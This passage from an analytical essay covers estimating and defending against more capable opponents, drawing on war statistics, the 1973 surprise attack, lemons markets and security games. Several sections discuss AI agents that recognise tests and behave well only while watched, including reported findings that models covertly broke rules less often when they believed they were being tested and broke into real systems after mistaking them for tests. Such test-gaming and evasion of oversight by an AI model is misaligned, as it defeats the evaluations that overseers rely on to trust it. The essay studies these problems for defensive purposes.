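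An earlier article with the same title, by Arreguín-Toft (2001), attributes the upsets to how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is an indirect defence, and terrorising civilians is an indirect attack. If both sides use the same approach, the stronger side can use its full power and should win quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the war should drag on until the stronger side gives up. The stronger side won 76% of the wars with matching approaches, while the weaker side won 63% of those with opposite ones. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

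Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), reports that these percentages come from 151 wars with matching approaches and only 22 with opposite ones. The weaker side won 14 of the 22, which is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 43% to 80%. Schu also found that the weaker side's share of victories in wars with matching approaches rose from 7% in 1800–1849 to 32% in 1950–2003, so something other than the choice of strategy must have helped it.

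Arreguín-Toft's figures support this objection. The two sides used opposite approaches in 5.9% of wars in the earliest period and 22.2% in the latest. If the weaker side had always won 23% of wars with matching approaches and 64% of wars with opposite approaches, this change would have raised its share of victories from about 26% to 32%. The actual rise was from 12% to 51%, so the change in strategies accounts for about a sixth of it.

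The classification also involves judgement. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and when the two sides changed strategies one after another, uses only the last combination. Arreguín-Toft concedes that the communists in Vietnam were losing militarily by 1969 but held out until the United States gave up. Schu takes this as evidence that willingness to keep fighting decided the war. A defender fighting for her own survival may be harder to wear down than the stronger sides that lost in these counts, because a great power can leave a distant war and survive.

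For someone facing a more capable opponent, the main limitation of these results is that they are based on counts of people and soldiers and don't measure skill. Some of the weaker sides may have had better commanders and others worse ones. A large material advantage often fails even when nobody has selected the opponent for its intelligence, but these results don't show how much more often it would fail against an opponent who reasons better.

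### What no amount of skill can do

In a solved game such as noughts and crosses, the result of perfect play by both sides is known, and no opponent, however intelligent, can do better than that against a perfect player. But this limit protects only players who can find the right moves. The masters who lost to Leela at queen-for-knight odds started from positions they would have won with perfect play.

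Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. AI Impacts works through the example of a pinball bouncing between three round disks. Two paths that are almost identical hit the curved edge at slightly different points, so they leave at different angles and spread apart before the next disk. If *R* is the radius of a disk and *L* the distance between disks, then

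uncertainty after *n* bounces ≥ starting uncertainty × (2*L*/*R*)^*n*

With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Someone who knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, will be wrong by 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so she can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents even a perfect instrument from doing much better.

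Long before that limit, each extra bounce requires much more precise measurement. An observer who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can follow it for three bounces before the uncertainty exceeds the radius of a disk. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends this to only seven bounces. A more capable agent might therefore build much better instruments and still predict only slightly further ahead.

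Yet some people are far better at pinball than others. As AI Impacts explains, experts avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers, hit it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and repeat. They need to predict only the next few seconds, because they can then correct the ball's course. An agent with a choice of plans can also avoid relying on long-range predictions. A saboteur who needs fog can't know in March whether a particular night in November will be foggy, but he can prepare and wait for a foggy night.

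A defender can therefore rely on chaos only if every route to the opponent's goal requires predicting a chaotic system. If a plan requires knowing the weather on a given date next year, she can discount it, but the opponent may have another plan that works in any weather.

Experiments also take time that faster thinking can't shorten. To learn how many patients survive for five years after a treatment, researchers have to wait five years. Suppose a project needs 10 months of thought and 20 months of waiting for results. An agent that thinks instantly would finish in 20 months instead of 30, so it would be only one and a half times as fast. It might finish sooner by running several experiments at once or by finding the answer in old records, so a defender has to consider whether the opponent has a quicker method before relying on the delay.

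### Making a rough estimate

A defender should first write down what the contest is, how long it will last and what counts as success. She then needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to use as a starting point. Suppose a player rated 2200 wants to predict her score in slow games against Leela at rook odds. If she uses the 31 games in Jerusalem as her reference class, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 0.33. The small sample widens this to a range of about 0.19 to 0.47.

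If she will have only three minutes, the 59 blitz games against leading grandmasters are a better reference class, and the estimate falls to about 0.02. This is a long extrapolation because she is some 500 points weaker than those grandmasters, but she should clearly expect to do much worse. Choosing the wrong reference class could mislead her far more than the small sample does. When it is unclear which class fits best, she should report results from more than one instead of averaging them, which would hide the disagreement.

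She also has to ask how each case got into the record. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that online results exaggerate the engine's strength, because people who start winning often stop or choose a harder setting, while those who lose keep trying. Many also play as fast as the engine does, though they don't need to. Famous conquests are even more selected, since few people remember expeditions that achieved nothing. She should also date her estimate, because engines improved so quickly that titotal's figures for queen odds would badly mislead a player facing the version of Leela available at the end of 2025.

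Outside chess the reference classes fit less well, so the range should be wider. Suppose a defender has ten times the resources of an opponent who reasons better. In Arreguín-Toft's wars, the weaker side won between 12% and 51% of the time, depending on the period. The opponent's skill is a reason to put its chance of winning near the top of that range or higher, and the defender's determination to survive is a reason to put it lower. Nobody has measured either effect in comparable cases, so the forecaster should state them as reasons for doubt and not invent a precise correction.

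A defender can sometimes make a decision with only a wide range for the opponent's chance of success, such as 12% to 51%. Suppose she stands to lose 100, and extra protection would halve that chance. The protection saves 6 on average if the chance is 12%, and about 25 if it is 51%. If it costs 4, it is worth buying anywhere in the range, so she doesn't need a better estimate. If it costs 10, it is worth buying only when the chance is above 20%, so she has a reason to look for more evidence first.

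## Weighing evidence that the opponent can shape

An agent that knows or guesses it is being watched can choose what a defender sees, and it may behave differently the rest of the time. Collecting more observations therefore doesn't always bring the defender closer to the truth. It usually does for an engineer measuring a river, because although the gauge may be faulty, the river doesn't change its level to mislead her.

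### A test that the opponent recognises

Suppose a company is deciding whether to give an agent access to its accounts, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is hostile. It runs a test that a friendly agent passes 95% of the time and a hostile one 20% of the time. If the agent passes, then

chance that it is hostile = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Suppose a hostile agent would recognise the test and behave well until it was over, and so would also pass 95% of the time. The chance that an agent is hostile after passing would still be 0.095/0.95, or 10%, so the company would have learned nothing. If a hostile agent were more careful than a friendly one and always passed, a pass would raise the chance slightly, to 10.5%.

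The company usually won't know whether a hostile agent would recognise the test. If it puts the chance of recognition at 50%, one pass lowers the chance of hostility to 6.3%. Repeating the test adds little, because ten passes in a row almost rule out a hostile agent that doesn't recognise the test, but one that does is as likely to pass every time as a friendly agent. However many times the agent passes, the chance of hostility never falls below 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so the company needs a different test to lower it further.

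AI developers have run into this problem. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model recognised many of the company's tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well when it did. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, reported that year that models covertly broke rules less often when they reasoned that someone was testing them. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. This doesn't show that the models are hostile, since a friendly model can also notice that a scenario looks artificial.

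A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, which may partly explain why Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security exercises in 2026.

### The surprise of October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to regain land they had lost in the 1967 war. Reservists made up four-fifths of the Israeli army. Israel counted on at least two days' warning to mobilise them, but according to Brookings' *Enigma*, it got a few hours. The war killed 2,656 Israelis.

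Israeli intelligence had plenty of information. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in. By 3 October, aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring. On 5 October, Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers from both countries.

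Military intelligence interpreted all this through an assumption, later known as "the concept", that the Arab states would not start a war they expected to lose. The assumption rested partly on reports from an excellent source, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of a former Egyptian president. Marwan had told Israel that President Anwar Sadat would not attack without long-range bombers and missiles that could reach Israeli cities. But during 1973 Marwan reported that Sadat had changed his mind and thought anti-aircraft missiles would give enough cover for a short advance across the Suez Canal.

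Sadat also had a different idea of victory. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*, he thought holding some territory for a few days would be enough to make the superpowers force both sides to negotiate. So even if Egypt was going to lose on the battlefield, as the Israelis expected, they could not safely conclude that it wouldn't attack.

Egypt disguised its preparations for the 1973 war as an exercise. It announced that the exercise would run from 1 to 7 October, called up reserves and moved ammunition to the canal. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, notes that such manoeuvres had taken place in earlier years, and that Sadat had repeatedly threatened war without starting one. Hardly any Egyptians knew that war was coming. Of the about 4,000 captured soldiers whom Israel later questioned, only one had known on 3 October that it would begin on the 6th.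 A soldier captured a few days before the war would probably have said, sincerely, that it was an exercise.

Repeated exercises can make a warning sign worthless. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance of war, and Egypt would certainly mass troops at the canal before attacking. If Egypt also massed troops in 10% of peaceful autumns, seeing them would raise the chance to about 34%. If it did so every autumn, the chance would stay at 5%. *Deception Through Perception* (Edmondson, 2020) reports that the exercises also let Egypt see where Israel would send its forces and how long that would take.

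A false alarm in the spring did further damage. Marwan had warned of an attack in mid-May, and Israel called up some reserves, but military intelligence thought war very unlikely and no attack came. On 3 October the head of research at military intelligence reminded Meir that his service had been right in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had taken the danger in May more seriously and found he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

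The analysts had some reason to discount the troop movements, but much less reason to discount the Soviet evacuation, because the Soviet Union had no need to fly families out of Egypt during an exercise. Israel even intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow said the Soviets expected an attack. Military intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low".

American analysts agreed with the Israeli estimate, but their agreement added little because it wasn't independent. The CIA had a September report that described the Syrian movements as preparations for war disguised as training. But Penney explains that the analysts assumed Israel would know if it was in danger, and found it hard to contradict Israel's judgement of its own security.

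*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, published in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, questions whether the concept was to blame. It traces that explanation to the Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry.

### Whether such surprises can be prevented

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can eliminate failures of this kind, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms fade with time, and leaders often hear a correct warning and dismiss it. The usual remedies also create new problems. For example, giving every dissenter an equal hearing helps wrong arguments as much as right ones.

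Preparing for the worst every time also has drawbacks. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack in any month, and a warning system raises the alarm before 90% of attacks and in 5% of peaceful months. Only about 15% of its alarms will be real. A government that mobilises every time will waste a lot of money and may start ignoring the alarms, while one that waits for stronger evidence will miss more attacks. An opponent can make this worse by deliberately causing false alarms.

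The record of past forecasts is also hard to learn from. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who denied every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and boasted, "I was only wrong twice." Counting correct years would make him look like an excellent forecaster. A good warning, meanwhile, may look wrong because it leads the attacker to call off the attack. Penney writes that negotiations had apparently averted an Egyptian attack in May 1973, so that month's alarm may have been more accurate than it seemed.

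Erik Dahl, a retired naval intelligence officer, is more hopeful. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* compares well-known failures with well-known successes, which shows what makes the difference better than studying failures alone. He argues that warnings prevent attacks when they are specific enough and leaders are willing to listen. The events of 1973 fit this fairly well. King Hussein gave no date when he warned Israel, which sent only a few reinforcements. Marwan warned on the night of 5 October that war would begin the next day, and by mid-morning on the 6th Meir had ordered a larger call-up. But Marwan expected the attack at six in the evening, and it came at two.

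Betts and Dahl can both be right, because failures may become rarer without disappearing. But a capable opponent will take most care to hide its specific plans, so Dahl's remedy is least likely to be available against one. Israel's later experience also gives Betts some support. Israelis had studied the failure of 1973 exhaustively, according to Military Strategy Magazine, yet the Hamas raid of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, took them by surprise. The reforms may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many other attacks they prevented.

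### The market for lemons

*Paranoia*, an essay on coping with deception, starts with a simple case from the economist George Akerlof in which people can't trust what they see. Used-car sellers know which cars are defective, or "lemons", but buyers don't.

Suppose there are equal numbers of good, middling and bad cars, worth $10,000, $7,000 and $2,000 to buyers, and each owner will sell for $1,000 less than that. If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car would sell. But they can't, and honest sellers can't prove how good their cars are, so buyers will pay at most the average value, about $6,300. The owners of good cars want at least $9,000, so they leave the market. The average value of the remaining cars is $4,500, which is less than the $6,000 the owners of middling cars want, so they leave too, and only the bad cars remain.

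A friendly agent can be in the same position as an honest seller. Suppose a company would gain 1 by giving a friendly agent access to its accounts and lose 20 by giving a hostile one access. If an agent that passes the test has a 2.3% chance of being hostile, the company expects to gain about 0.5 by granting access. If the chance is still 10%, it expects to lose 1.1, so it should refuse, even though nine out of ten agents it turns away are friendly.

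Car buyers can usually find out whether a car is a lemon by paying for an inspection. But in *Paranoia*, the dealer selling the lemons also owns the inspection company, and then opens another company to certify the inspectors. A capable opponent would likewise try to influence whatever the defender uses to check on it, and an opponent that could predict the defender completely would know in advance which checks she would trust.

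### Evidence that is harder to shape

The most useful evidence is evidence that the opponent can't affect. Sadat told the Soviet ambassador that war was imminent, but he couldn't control the Soviet evacuation that followed, and he later complained bitterly about it. Egypt's airline also moved its planes to Libya on 5 October, which helped Marwan work out when the attack would come. But both signs appeared only a day before the war. Looking for such side effects also takes a lot of work, because the defender doesn't know where they will appear, and a more capable opponent will leave fewer of them.

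Some signals are informative because faking them would leave the sender worse off. Suppose a car dealer promises to refund the full $10,000 price if the car breaks down within a year. If 5% of good cars break down, the promise costs an honest dealer about $500 per car, leaving him with $9,500, more than the $9,000 he would have accepted. If 90% of lemons break down, a dishonest dealer expects to refund $9,000 per car. Even counting the value of the car he gets back, he is left with at most $1,900, less than the $2,000 he could get by selling it openly as a lemon.

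Honest dealers have to pay for this signal, and it works only if the dealer will still be in business in a year. An opponent with enough to gain may also be willing to pay for a false signal, as Egypt was when it called up reserves for an exercise. How hard a signal is to fake also depends on who is faking it. A long, careful letter is good evidence of effort from a person, but not from an AI system that can write one in seconds.

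A defender can also look for records from before the agent had a motive to deceive. A car's repair bills from years before its owner thought of selling are more convincing than a description he writes for the sale. But old records go out of date. Most experts think Marwan was a genuine spy, and his early reports described Sadat's thinking well. They misled Israel because analysts kept relying on them after Sadat changed his plans. An agent that plans far ahead may also have had a motive to deceive earlier than the defender thinks.

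Independent auditors help if they don't share the first examiner's mistakes. If a hostile agent has an independent 20% chance of passing each of two tests, and a friendly one has a 95% chance, two passes lower the probability of hostility from 10% to about 0.5%. If the second auditor only repeats the first one's findings, the probability stays at 2.3%, where it was after one pass. Auditors also charge fees, and giving them access to secrets creates more opportunities for leaks.

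Analysts assigned to challenge a judgment may also lose their independence. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission recommended that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, do its own analysis so that it could challenge military intelligence. But the Mossad also managed Israel's relations with the Phalangists, a Christian militia in Lebanon. According to Brookings, close contact with the militia turned the Mossad into its advocate. Military intelligence was reluctant to challenge the Mossad's view that the Phalangists were trustworthy, and in September 1982 the Phalangists massacred civilians in two Palestinian refugee camps.

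Finally, the defender can close some of the channels through which the opponent can influence her. American courts keep much of the evidence in a case from the jury so that lawyers have fewer ways to mislead it. But closing channels also loses her accurate information. *Paranoia* describes how its writer stopped believing the US Centers for Disease Control during the COVID-19 pandemic, while recognising that many good scientists probably still worked there. If Israel had ignored all its spies in 1973 for fear of deception, it would have lost the only warning that gave a date.

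### When suspicion goes too far

When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin talks that led to peace, Israeli military intelligence thought the visit might be part of a deception. This was understandable after the surprise attack of 1973, but if the government had acted on that suspicion, it could have missed the chance to end the conflict. Suspicion can also make an organisation worse at finding its enemies. *Paranoia* warns that a company that dismisses everyone who seems disloyal may be left with only the most competent schemers.

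In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) used computer simulations to show how reasoning too deeply about others can backfire. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money and keeps the rest if the receiver accepts. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The simplest senders either make random offers or start low and offer more after each refusal. A receiver who understands this can refuse the second kind's low offers until they improve. Refusing a random sender is pointless because it doesn't affect later offers.

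A cleverer sender exploits the receiver by pretending to be random. It starts with a fairly high offer and then makes low ones, which the receiver accepts because it thinks refusing a random sender is useless. A more suspicious receiver expects this trick and does better against the cleverer sender, but it needs about five rounds to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for the less suspicious receiver.

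The suspicious receiver does worst against the simple sender that starts low. It expects a clever sender to start high, so it concludes that this one is random and accepts its low offers. Because the receiver never refuses, the sender never offers more, and the receiver doesn't find out that it was wrong. It earns less than a receiver that reasons less deeply would.

The result depends partly on how Alon and colleagues built the suspicious receiver, which can't consider that a sender might be following the simple rule. They suggest that a receiver that allowed for several levels of sophistication might avoid the mistake, though it would need more computation. Even the suspicious receiver could have discovered its error, while giving up very little, by refusing a few low offers early and seeing whether they improved.

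## Choosing a defence by modelling the opponent's decision

A defender who knows something about her opponent's aims and beliefs can work out, from his point of view, what he would do if he saw each defence she is considering. The resulting attack probabilities change with the defence, so they avoid Brown and Cox's main objection to fixed probabilities.

Adversarial risk analysis is a formal version of this procedure. It assumes that the opponent has an agenda and that the defender knows only part of it. Chance's *Adversarial Risk Analysis* criticises classical game theory for assuming that the opponent can reason almost without limit, and classical risk analysis for treating him like nature, which has no agenda.

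### The steps

The method is simplest when the defender moves first and the attacker sees what she has done. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, use steps like these:

1. Write down the defender's problem: the defences she can choose, the attacks she may face, and how good or bad each combination would be for her.
2. Write down the attacker's problem as he would see it.
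3. Give a probability distribution to everything in his problem that she doesn't know, such as how much he values each target and how likely he thinks he is to succeed.
4. For each defence, draw one set of values from those distributions, find the attack that would then be best for him, and repeat this thousands of times.
5. Use the share of draws in which he picks an attack as the probability of that attack.
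6. Choose the defence with the best expected result for her.

If *p*(*a*|*d*) is the probability of attack *a* after defence *d*, and *u*(*d*, *a*) is how much she values the result, then

best defence = the *d* that maximises Σₐ *p*(*a*|*d*) *u*(*d*, *a*)

Suppose an attacker can strike site A, with a 30% chance of success, or site B, with a 60% chance. The defender knows that B is worth 4 to the attacker, but A could be worth anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. Attacking B gives the attacker an expected gain of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Attacking A gives him more only if A is worth more than 8 to him, so the probability of an attack on A is 20%.

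If she strengthens B so that his chance of success there falls to 30%, attacking B gives him only 1.2, and A is the better target whenever it is worth more than 4. The probability of an attack on A rises to 0.6, although nothing about A has changed. If losing A would cost her 100 and losing B would cost her 50, her expected losses are:

| Chance of success at B | Probability of an attack on A | Defender's expected loss |
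|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 30 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 24 |
| 0% | 1 | 30 |

Strengthening B saves her 6, but she would have expected it to save 12 if she had left the attack probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8. Making B impregnable would save her nothing, even if it were free, because every attack would then go to A.

### What the attacker expects her to do

The problem is harder if the attacker has to choose without seeing the defence. His choice then depends on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua model these beliefs level by level until the defender has no more information to add. She then uses a distribution that favours no answer and checks whether a different distribution would change the recommendation. If it would, she needs more intelligence about the attacker.

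In one example, a government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. It thinks there is an 80% chance of facing one class of terrorist and a 20% chance of facing another, whose reasoning it knows less about. In 10,000 simulated decisions for each class, the first tried to hijack a plane 84% of the time and the second 39%. Weighted by the chance of facing each class, the overall rate is 75%. On a scale where 100 is the best outcome, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9.

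The figures are invented, but they show how accurate such a forecast has to be. With these payoffs, marshals are the better choice if the probability of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%, so the government could be badly wrong about what the terrorists think it believes and still make the right decision.

### Committing to a random schedule

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. In the security version, the defender has too few guards for all her targets, so she chooses how often to protect each one and draws each day's schedule at random. The attacker can learn these odds by watching, but not the next day's schedule.

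Suppose one patrol has to cover two airport terminals. The attacker gains 10 from attacking the first terminal if it is unguarded, 5 from attacking the second if it is unguarded, and nothing from attacking a guarded terminal. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol spends a share *c* of days at the first terminal, the attacker's expected gain is 10(1 − *c*) there and 5*c* at the second. These are equal when *c* is 2/3, and the attacker can then expect only about 3.3 at either terminal. If the defender divided the days equally, the attacker could expect 5 by attacking the first.

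Los Angeles International Airport began using this kind of game in 2007 to place checkpoints on its approach roads and schedule dog patrols in its terminals. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers set the payoffs with the help of airport safety experts, based on how many people an attack could kill. Attacks are too rare to show whether the system prevents them, but the police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they started using it, and they kept it for ten years. This is some evidence that the patrols improved, but something else could have caused the increase, and a smuggler is easier to surprise than a terrorist who has studied the airport.

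The US Coast Guard used a similar system to schedule patrols, including ferry escorts, in several ports. Its evaluation found that patrols became less predictable. It also reported more illicit activity in the port, with no extra boats or crew, presumably because the patrols were finding more of it.

Fare evasion on the Los Angeles subway made a better test because it happens often enough to measure. The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers built a version that allowed for interruptions. In a 21-day trial in 2013, officers using this version caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual patrols. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes the project as the largest field evaluation of security games up to then.

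The tests against poaching mainly measured how well a model predicted where snares would be. In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, researchers sent rangers to two rarely patrolled areas that their model had marked as likely targets. The rangers found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. In an eight-month test covering 27 areas, they found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where the model predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low one. These results show that the model could help rangers find snares, but not whether poachers set fewer snares or moved elsewhere.

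*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) credits security games with saving the US government more than $100 million. That is good evidence that security games use resources well. But fare evaders and poachers are not more capable than the people who design the patrols, so these results don't show how well the method would work against a more capable opponent.

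### Opponents who reason a few steps or make mistakes

Level-k reasoning models an opponent who thinks only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes the limit of infinitely many levels as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

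*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a military convoy moving through a city. At each step the insurgents can reinforce one nearby junction, which reduces its value to the convoy by 30%. Suppose the best junction is worth 10 and the second-best is worth 8. A simple insurgent leader reinforces the best junction, cutting its value to 7, so the convoy's commander should go to the second-best. A leader who expects her to do that reinforces the second-best junction instead, cutting its value to 5.6, so she should go to the best one. If *q* is the probability that the leader is simple, the best junction is worth 10 − 3*q* on average and the second-best is worth 5.6 + 2.4*q*. She should avoid the best junction only if *q* is above about 81%.

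After each move, the commander compares what she found with what she expected and revises *q*. In simulations on a grid of 36 junctions, she did better when her beliefs about the junctions were accurate and when she allowed for both kinds of leader. However, the simulated leader was always one of those two kinds or absent.

Quantal response assumes that the attacker chooses better attacks more often, but sometimes makes mistakes. In its usual form, the probability of attack *a* is

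*p*(*a*) = e^(*λU*(*a*)) / Σ_b e^(*λU*(*b*))

where *U*(*a*) is his expected gain from *a*, the sum covers all the attacks open to him, and *λ* measures how reliably he picks the best. Suppose site A is worth 5 to the attacker in the two-site example, so that he can expect 1.5 from attacking A and 2.4 from attacking B. He chooses B half the time if *λ* is 0, 71% of the time if it is 1, and 99% of the time if it is 5.

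The Coast Guard's system used quantal response, and *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) counts it among the first deployed systems to assume an imperfectly rational attacker. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports experiments in which defenders did better when they allowed for such imperfections.

Rios and Rios Insua object to a related shortcut that sets each attack's probability in proportion to the attacker's expected gain. They argue that an attacker who maximises his expected gain would always choose the best attack, however small its advantage. In their own method, the probabilities reflect the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker wants, so they can stay spread across several attacks even if the attacker never makes a mistake. A more capable attacker's aims may be just as hard to discover, even though he makes fewer mistakes.

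### What the defender has to know

| Method | Assumption about the attacker | What the defender has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game theory | Makes the best reply, and both sides know each other's values and beliefs | His exact values and his estimates of success |
| Stackelberg security game | Sees how often she guards each target, then picks the best one | His gain at each target, guarded and unguarded |
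| Adversarial risk analysis | Usually picks the best attack by his own values and beliefs | Probability distributions for those values and beliefs |
| Level-k reasoning | Makes the best reply to a player one level below | His level, his values, and what a level-0 player would do |
| Quantal response | Picks better attacks more often | His values and how often he makes mistakes |

These methods can be combined. For example, an analyst using adversarial risk analysis can apply level-k reasoning to work out what the attacker expects. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) finds that judging an attacker's likely decisions directly is complex, and that adversarial risk analysis helps by splitting the task into smaller judgements. However, the analyst has to make many of these smaller judgements. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis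 (Overview)*, list what each approach needs and conclude that all of them take significant effort.

Some security games assume that the attacker knows the probabilities behind the patrol schedule, though he may not be able to watch long enough to learn them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate doubts about whether the assumption always fits. Kim and colleagues defend it as a conservative choice, because a policy that works when part of it leaks is likely to work when less does. That caution is a strength against a more capable opponent. But the assumption covers only what he knows about the patrols, and he may also know more than the defender about the targets.

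### An opponent who reasons more levels deep

Banks and colleagues note that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. A defender can't assume the same of an AI system. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that working memory, emotion and time pressure limit how deeply people reason. It argues that the depth of a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering, depends instead on its computing budget, the length of text it can handle and its training. The model's owner may be able to increase that depth by spending more money.

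Depth is also hard to observe. In the convoy example, a leader who reasons one step further than the second kind would expect the commander to go to the best junction and would reinforce it, as the simple leader does. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) notes that many standard games have this problem, and constructs games in which each depth leads to a different action. It uses them to test four language models for depths of up to 10.

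A capable opponent can exploit the ambiguity. The insurgent leader could reinforce the best junction several times until the commander is confident that he is simple, and then ambush her at the second-best when it matters most. She can't protect herself just by assuming that he reasons very deeply, because that may be wrong too. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the more suspicious receiver did worst against a simple sender.

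Banks and colleagues suggest that a defender can use a mixture of opponent types. She might give a probability of 1/3 each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, a level-0 opponent and a level-1 opponent, and then choose the defence that does best on average. This is better than assuming a single type, but it protects her only against the types she includes, and an opponent who can imitate one of them can influence how she revises the probabilities.

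### An opponent who holds better information

Rios and Rios Insua's second example shows what a defender can gain by predicting an opponent's mistake, and it can also show what she risks. The defender has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites. A site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the resources, so she has a 50% chance of coming through unharmed, whichever site the attacker chooses. She believes he overestimates the share at site 1. If she moves any resources, he will see what she moves and try to infer the original split from it.

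In the solution, the defender moves 15% of her resources from site 1 to site 2. The attacker takes this as a sign that site 1 had more than it needed, so he attacks site 2 with probability 0.94. Site 2 now has 65% of the resources, and her chance of a successful defence rises to about 63%.

If the attacker knows the true split, he will attack site 1, which has only 35%. The plan therefore does 13 percentage points better than the equal split if her beliefs about him are right, and 15 points worse if he knows. She should keep the equal split if she thinks the chance that he knows is more than about 47%. Adversarial risk analysis can include that possibility, but only if she thinks of it and has some basis for estimating its probability. A capable attacker may also have led her to believe that he overestimates site 1.

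### An option missing from the model

The first two-site example also assumes that the defender has listed every target. Suppose she has overlooked a site C, which is worth 4 to the attacker. He has a 50% chance of success there, and she would lose 90 if he succeeded.

Before the defender strengthens B, the attacker ignores C, because he expects to gain 2 there and 2.4 at B. She has no attacks on C to learn from, and her model predicts his behaviour well. After she strengthens B, he expects to gain only 1.2 there, so he attacks C unless A is worth more than about 6.7 to him. The probability of an attack is now 1/3 at A, 2/3 at C and 0 at B.

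Her expected loss is 1/3 × 0.3 × 100 + 2/3 × 0.5 × 90 = 40, not the 24 her model predicted. It would have been only 30 if she had left B alone. Her arithmetic and her estimates for A and B were correct, but the defence increased her expected loss because it led the attacker to choose an option she hadn't listed.

If she sets aside a 10% probability for "something else" under every defence, with the same loss each time, all the defences look worse but the same one still looks best. She has to ask whether a particular defence would make an unlisted attack more likely. If she thinks there is a chance *r* that a site like C exists, strengthening B gives an expected loss of 24 + 16*r*, so it is worth doing only if *r* is below 37.5%. But she needs figures for C to calculate this, so she can do it only if C is already on her list.

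Banks and colleagues can fairly answer that standard game theory needs a list of options too. They also argue that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible, when many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating. Rios and Rios Insua add that modelling the opponent's decision can handle attackers who don't maximise their expected gain. These are good reasons to use the method against a familiar opponent, but weaker ones against a more capable opponent, who is more likely to find site C and to notice when a new defence makes it worth attacking.

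### Uses against AI threats

Work on AI threats in 2025 and 2026 has used leader-follower games more than full adversarial risk analysis. Kim and colleagues propose assigning people to test an AI system the way planners assign patrols that can't cover every location. An auditor would divide reviewers among areas such as medicine and programming partly at random, with more attention to areas where a failure would do more harm. Random audits could also protect the human feedback used in training, since an attacker who corrupts 1 to 5% of that feedback can noticeably change a model's behaviour. The attackers in the proposal are mostly people, but they can also represent a system's worst failures.

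The proposal has not had a field test like the one on the subway. Kim and colleagues recognise that an airport has a fixed list of terminals, while a language model has an open-ended range of tasks, and that developers often don't know how harmful a failure would be. Sites missing from the defender's list are therefore likely to be a common problem.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) replaces perfectly rational players with language models and applies the resulting game to spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead estimates how much AI adds to the expected harm in nine scenarios, and recommends using these estimates to set priorities.

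Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate what it takes to deter someone from searching an AI system for a flaw. The defender is looking for the same flaw, and if the attacker finds it first, he can use it until she repairs the damage. He gives up if

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr*/*c*

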